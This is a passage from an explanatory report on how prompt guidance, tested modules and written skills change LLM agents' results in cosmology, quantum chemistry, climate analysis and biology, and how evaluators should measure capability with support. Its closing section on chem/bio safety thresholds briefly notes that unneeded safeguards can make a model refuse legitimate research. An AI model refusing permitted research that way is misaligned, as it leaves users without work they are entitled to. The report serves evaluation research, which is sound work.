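which is about 160,000 at ℓ = 1,000. A one-line note would fix that factor, but every run also omitted the part of the signal that comes from gravitational waves, so the task would still have failed. In the other task, the agent correctly calculated a value for each scale and then averaged them all into a single number. A short instruction probably would have fixed that.

Rawat and Flek state that all three systems used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, although their method description refers readers to a code repository for the models behind CMBAgent. The strongest models of late 2026 probably remember more of CAMB's commands and would gain less from the documentation, so the rise to 0.85 is a poor guide to what guidance adds for them.

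### A decision procedure for ORCA

Guidance helped a newer model with a harder kind of calculation. In *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?*, Lee and Rondinelli (2026) had an agent running on Claude Opus 5 use ORCA to study excited states, which molecules enter when they absorb light. Their method requires the user to choose an active space, a small set of electrons and orbitals that the program treats more exactly than the rest. If the choice is poor, the calculation can converge smoothly to a different state from the one the chemist wanted.

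The agent had to calculate 558 excitation energies for 84 molecules, given their structures. One version had the ORCA manual and a database of earlier calculations. Another also had a "decision ladder", eight rules in order of priority. The rules begin with crashed jobs, then cover calculations that converged to the wrong state or used too small an active space. The agent may overrule them if it records its reasons.

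Lee and Rondinelli counted an energy as covered if they could unambiguously match the agent's state to the reference state. The ladder raised coverage from 24.9% to 44.1%. It helped most where a rule described what to look for. One rule explains how to find Rydberg states, in which an electron moves far out from the molecule, and coverage of these rose from 6 to 57 out of 124. None of the rules is specific to transition metals, and coverage of their states rose only from 9 to 10 out of 48.

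Claude Opus 5 could probably have defined a Rydberg state without the ladder. But knowing the definition doesn't help a chemist who never thinks to look for such a state, and the agent had a rule to look for one. Lee and Rondinelli's result is good evidence that the model can carry out an expert's procedure, but weaker evidence that it could have worked out the procedure itself.

The ladder didn't make individual energies more accurate. The average error fell from 0.373 to 0.339 eV, but the two versions had solved different sets of states. On the 109 states that both identified, the error was slightly higher with the ladder, at 0.268 eV compared with 0.242 eV. The ladder gave users more good energies, but it also produced 46 that were wrong by more than 0.5 eV, compared with 22 without it.

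Part of the gain may come from persistence. The version with the ladder ran 576 calculations, compared with 131 for the other. Agents with the ladder learn that a recurring failure means the last fix was wrong, and that several other fixes usually remain. Lee and Rondinelli didn't test a version that was only told to keep trying, so the study can't separate the value of the chemistry in the rules from that of the extra attempts.

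A third version also received the published settings for each calculation. It covered 67.7% of the energies, with an average error of 0.023 eV, and mostly missed the rest because it ran out of its eight attempts. Some of the remaining error arose because ORCA weights the states in a calculation differently from MOLPRO, the program used for the reference values. The ladder includes this difference, but the agent still overlooked it several times. The average error was 0.045 eV for 56 states with the wrong weights and 0.008 eV for 22 states where the agent corrected them.

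### Limiting the agent to tested modules

A harness can also take decisions away from the agent. In *ESFlow*, a system for analysing the output of climate models, a language model reads a catalogue of tested analysis modules and writes a plan for combining them, which an ordinary program then carries out. In the 2026 preprint *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, ESFlow's developers compare this approach with letting the same six language models write their own Python code. They ran each approach 168 times across seven tasks about water on land.

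With the modules, 137 runs succeeded and eight were silent failures. With free code, nine succeeded, 27 were silent failures and 111 crashed. The team then let the models use the error messages to debug crashed runs up to three times. Of the 111 crashed free-code runs, 61 finished after debugging, but 39 of those gave silently wrong results. This raised the share of silent failures among all free-code runs from 16% to about 40%.

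The gap between the two approaches is probably smaller than these figures suggest. According to an anonymous referee, a run counted as a success only if its numbers matched the reference bit for bit. The referee asked whether the grader allowed any tolerance, because free code could give a scientifically equivalent answer that differs in the last digits. A plan that uses the same modules as the reference would match exactly, even if a module had an error. The referee also asked whether the models writing free code could use the modules. If they couldn't, the comparison mixes the benefit of tested tools with the benefit of restricting the agent.

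The three most capable models reached 100% with the modules, which shows that they could choose and connect the right tools, though most of the science was built into the modules. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5, which were no longer the strongest by late 2026, so newer models may do better with free code. Anthropic argues that a lack of dependable programs for querying databases also holds back biology agents, and that better reasoning alone won't solve this.

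### Written skills

Users can also give an agent a skill, which is written instructions that it opens when a task calls for them. In *Scientific Agent Skills*, Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) offer a free library of 163 skills for scientific work, including guidance on which statistical test a field accepts. They didn't test whether the skills improve results.

Tests of skills in other areas give mixed results. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) cites SkillsBench, an 86-task benchmark in which skills written by people raised pass rates by 16.2 percentage points and skills written by models brought no overall benefit. People probably supplied knowledge the models lacked, since otherwise the models' own skills might have helped too. But *Skill Availability and Presentation Granularity in Large-Language-Model Agents* (2026) found that detailed checklists weren't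 reliably better than general principles on 30 selected SkillsBench tasks. A model that does as well with the principle alone can presumably work out the steps.

Guidance can also do harm. *ORAgentBench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 problems from operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. Skills written by experts raised its pass rate by about four points on hard tasks but lowered it by about three on easier ones. Following a procedure sometimes made the agent more confident but not more accurate. This could make silent errors harder to notice, because a user may trust a wrong number more after seeing a completed checklist.

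### Full and reduced guidance

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark gives the best evidence on recent models, because it varies both the guidance and the length of the task. Fifty-two single tasks come with both a full and a reduced prompt. In one of them, the agent calculates how vibrations cross the boundary between silicon and germanium. The full prompt names the method and explains how to tell which vibrations travel through the crystal, while the reduced prompt only defines the quantities to report. Workflows join three or four such tasks.

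| Model | Single tasks, full guidance | Single tasks, reduced guidance | Workflows, full guidance | Workflows, reduced guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 96% | 94% | 100% | 88% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94% | 94% | 100% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% | 88% | 92% | 75% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 90% | 83% | 79% | 54% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 63% | 54% | 42% | 50% |

GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46 of the 52 single tasks with either prompt, so it seems to have known the methods that the reduced prompts left out. It did worse only on long workflows with reduced guidance, where it had to plan the whole calculation as well as carry it out. Its failures there included both wrong physics and correct ideas that it implemented wrongly.

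Its drop from 22 to 18 successful runs out of 24 could easily be chance. But GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon show the same pattern, and the three models together failed 2 of 72 workflow runs with full guidance and 12 of 72 with reduced guidance. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large, although the runs aren't fully independent because each model attempted the same eight workflows three times. GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored highest on single tasks, wasn't tested on the workflows or with reduced guidance, so it isn't known whether it would do worse too.

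The team removed only advice that the grader doesn't check, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the prompt revealed a graded setting, such as the van der Waals correction. This makes it a fairer test of latent ability than one in which the guidance contains the answer. But even ungraded advice can spare the model part of a scientist's job. *GeneBench-Pro*, a benchmark for biological data analysis, contrasts highly specified prompts with real work, in which analysts must decide which questions the data can answer, choose a method and diagnose its failures. Long workflows with reduced guidance are closest to real work, and in Zhang and colleagues' tests nearly every model scored lowest on them.

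### Performance as deployed and performance with support

A scientist who wants to delegate a calculation needs to know how the agent performs with the prompt, tools and time she would actually give it. A silent error counts fully against the agent here, because she would receive the wrong number. It counts even if one more sentence in the prompt would have prevented it, unless she would have known to write that sentence.

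Someone planning to build a better harness, or worried about misuse, needs to know how well the agent performs when a well-equipped user supports it. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for getting a model to show its full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a model that leaves out the elicitation is really a claim about one testing configuration. By that standard, both of Park and colleagues' figures for the lithium script are sound, as long as each comes with a description of the help the agent had.

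To estimate performance with support, rerunning the tasks with correct usage stated in the prompt is more reliable than dropping the runs that failed through misuse. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 100 runs right, fails 30 because of a wrong unit and fails 20 because of wrong science. Dropping the 30 runs raises its score from 50% to 71%, but this assumes that the agent would have got those runs right as often as the others. If the unit errors occurred mostly in harder tasks, the true figure is lower. If the evaluator instead states the unit in the prompt and 12 of the 30 runs then succeed, the agent's score with support is 62%.

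The evaluator should also test the instruction on tasks she didn't use to write it, since one written after reading the failed runs may fit only those runs. A control group should get the same time and number of attempts. Otherwise, as in the ORCA study, extra effort can look like the effect of guidance. Time alone can make a large difference. In Zhang and colleagues' workflows with reduced guidance, Qwen3.8-Max failed 16 of 24 runs, 14 of them because of the time limit.

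As models improve, performance with support may depend less on help with crashes. LatchBio's company blog post *How Good is Opus 5 at Biology?* reports that Claude Opus 5 caused 1.4 errors per run, compared with 1.8 for Opus 4.8, and usually recovered within one turn. These counts include only errors the agent could see, not silent ones.

### When a score feeds a safety threshold

Some developers test whether a model could help someone cause serious harm with chemistry or biology, and add safeguards if the results reach a threshold. Overestimating this ability leads to unnecessary safeguards, which can delay a useful model or make it refuse legitimate research, while underestimating it can lead to the release of a dangerous model without enough protection.

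Let p be the probability that the model has the dangerous ability despite a low score, U the cost of missing it and O the cost of unnecessary safeguards. Adding safeguards is the better choice if

pU > (1 − p)O, or p > O / (O + U).

If missing an ability is 20 times as bad as adding an unnecessary safeguard, safeguards are worthwhile once the probability that the agent has the ability exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. When a low score is caused by a wrong unit or an unknown file name, that probability can easily still be above 5%. Underestimating the agent is therefore usually the worse mistake, so the test should measure performance with support.

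Support matters here because a model can add risk without making scientific discoveries. It may only have to reduce the expertise that people need to use existing biological tools, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a RAND report by Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), found that agents can carry out initial interactions with such tools and recommended targeted tests of the agents' design abilities.

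A user without expertise couldn't supply the missing instruction or notice a silent error, so one objection is that these errors limit the harm such a user could do. They do while they last, but an expert needs to write an instruction only once for others to copy it, and harnesses improve after a model's release. The objection is stronger when the guidance contains nearly all the expertise. An expert who has to supply every decision gains little from the agent except speed, so the evaluator should compare the expert's results with and without the agent.

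In April 2026, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For tests where the model used tools, SecureBio reported one average that counted refusals as zero and another that excluded runs with refusals, which partly separates the two kinds of performance. Vals AI, which runs Anthropic's BioMysteryBench on various models, counts refusals caused by content filters as failures, which suits a measure of performance as deployed.

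SecureBio's reviewers also saw in the transcripts that the model sometimes made simple tool-use errors, such as wrong indentation in a Python script. These errors can hide ability just as refusals can, but the results are not corrected for them. An evaluator could let the model fix the errors, run the tasks again and report both scores. Wrong indentation is easy to find because the script won't run. To correct for a silent error, the reviewers would first have to notice it in a run that appeared to have gone well.
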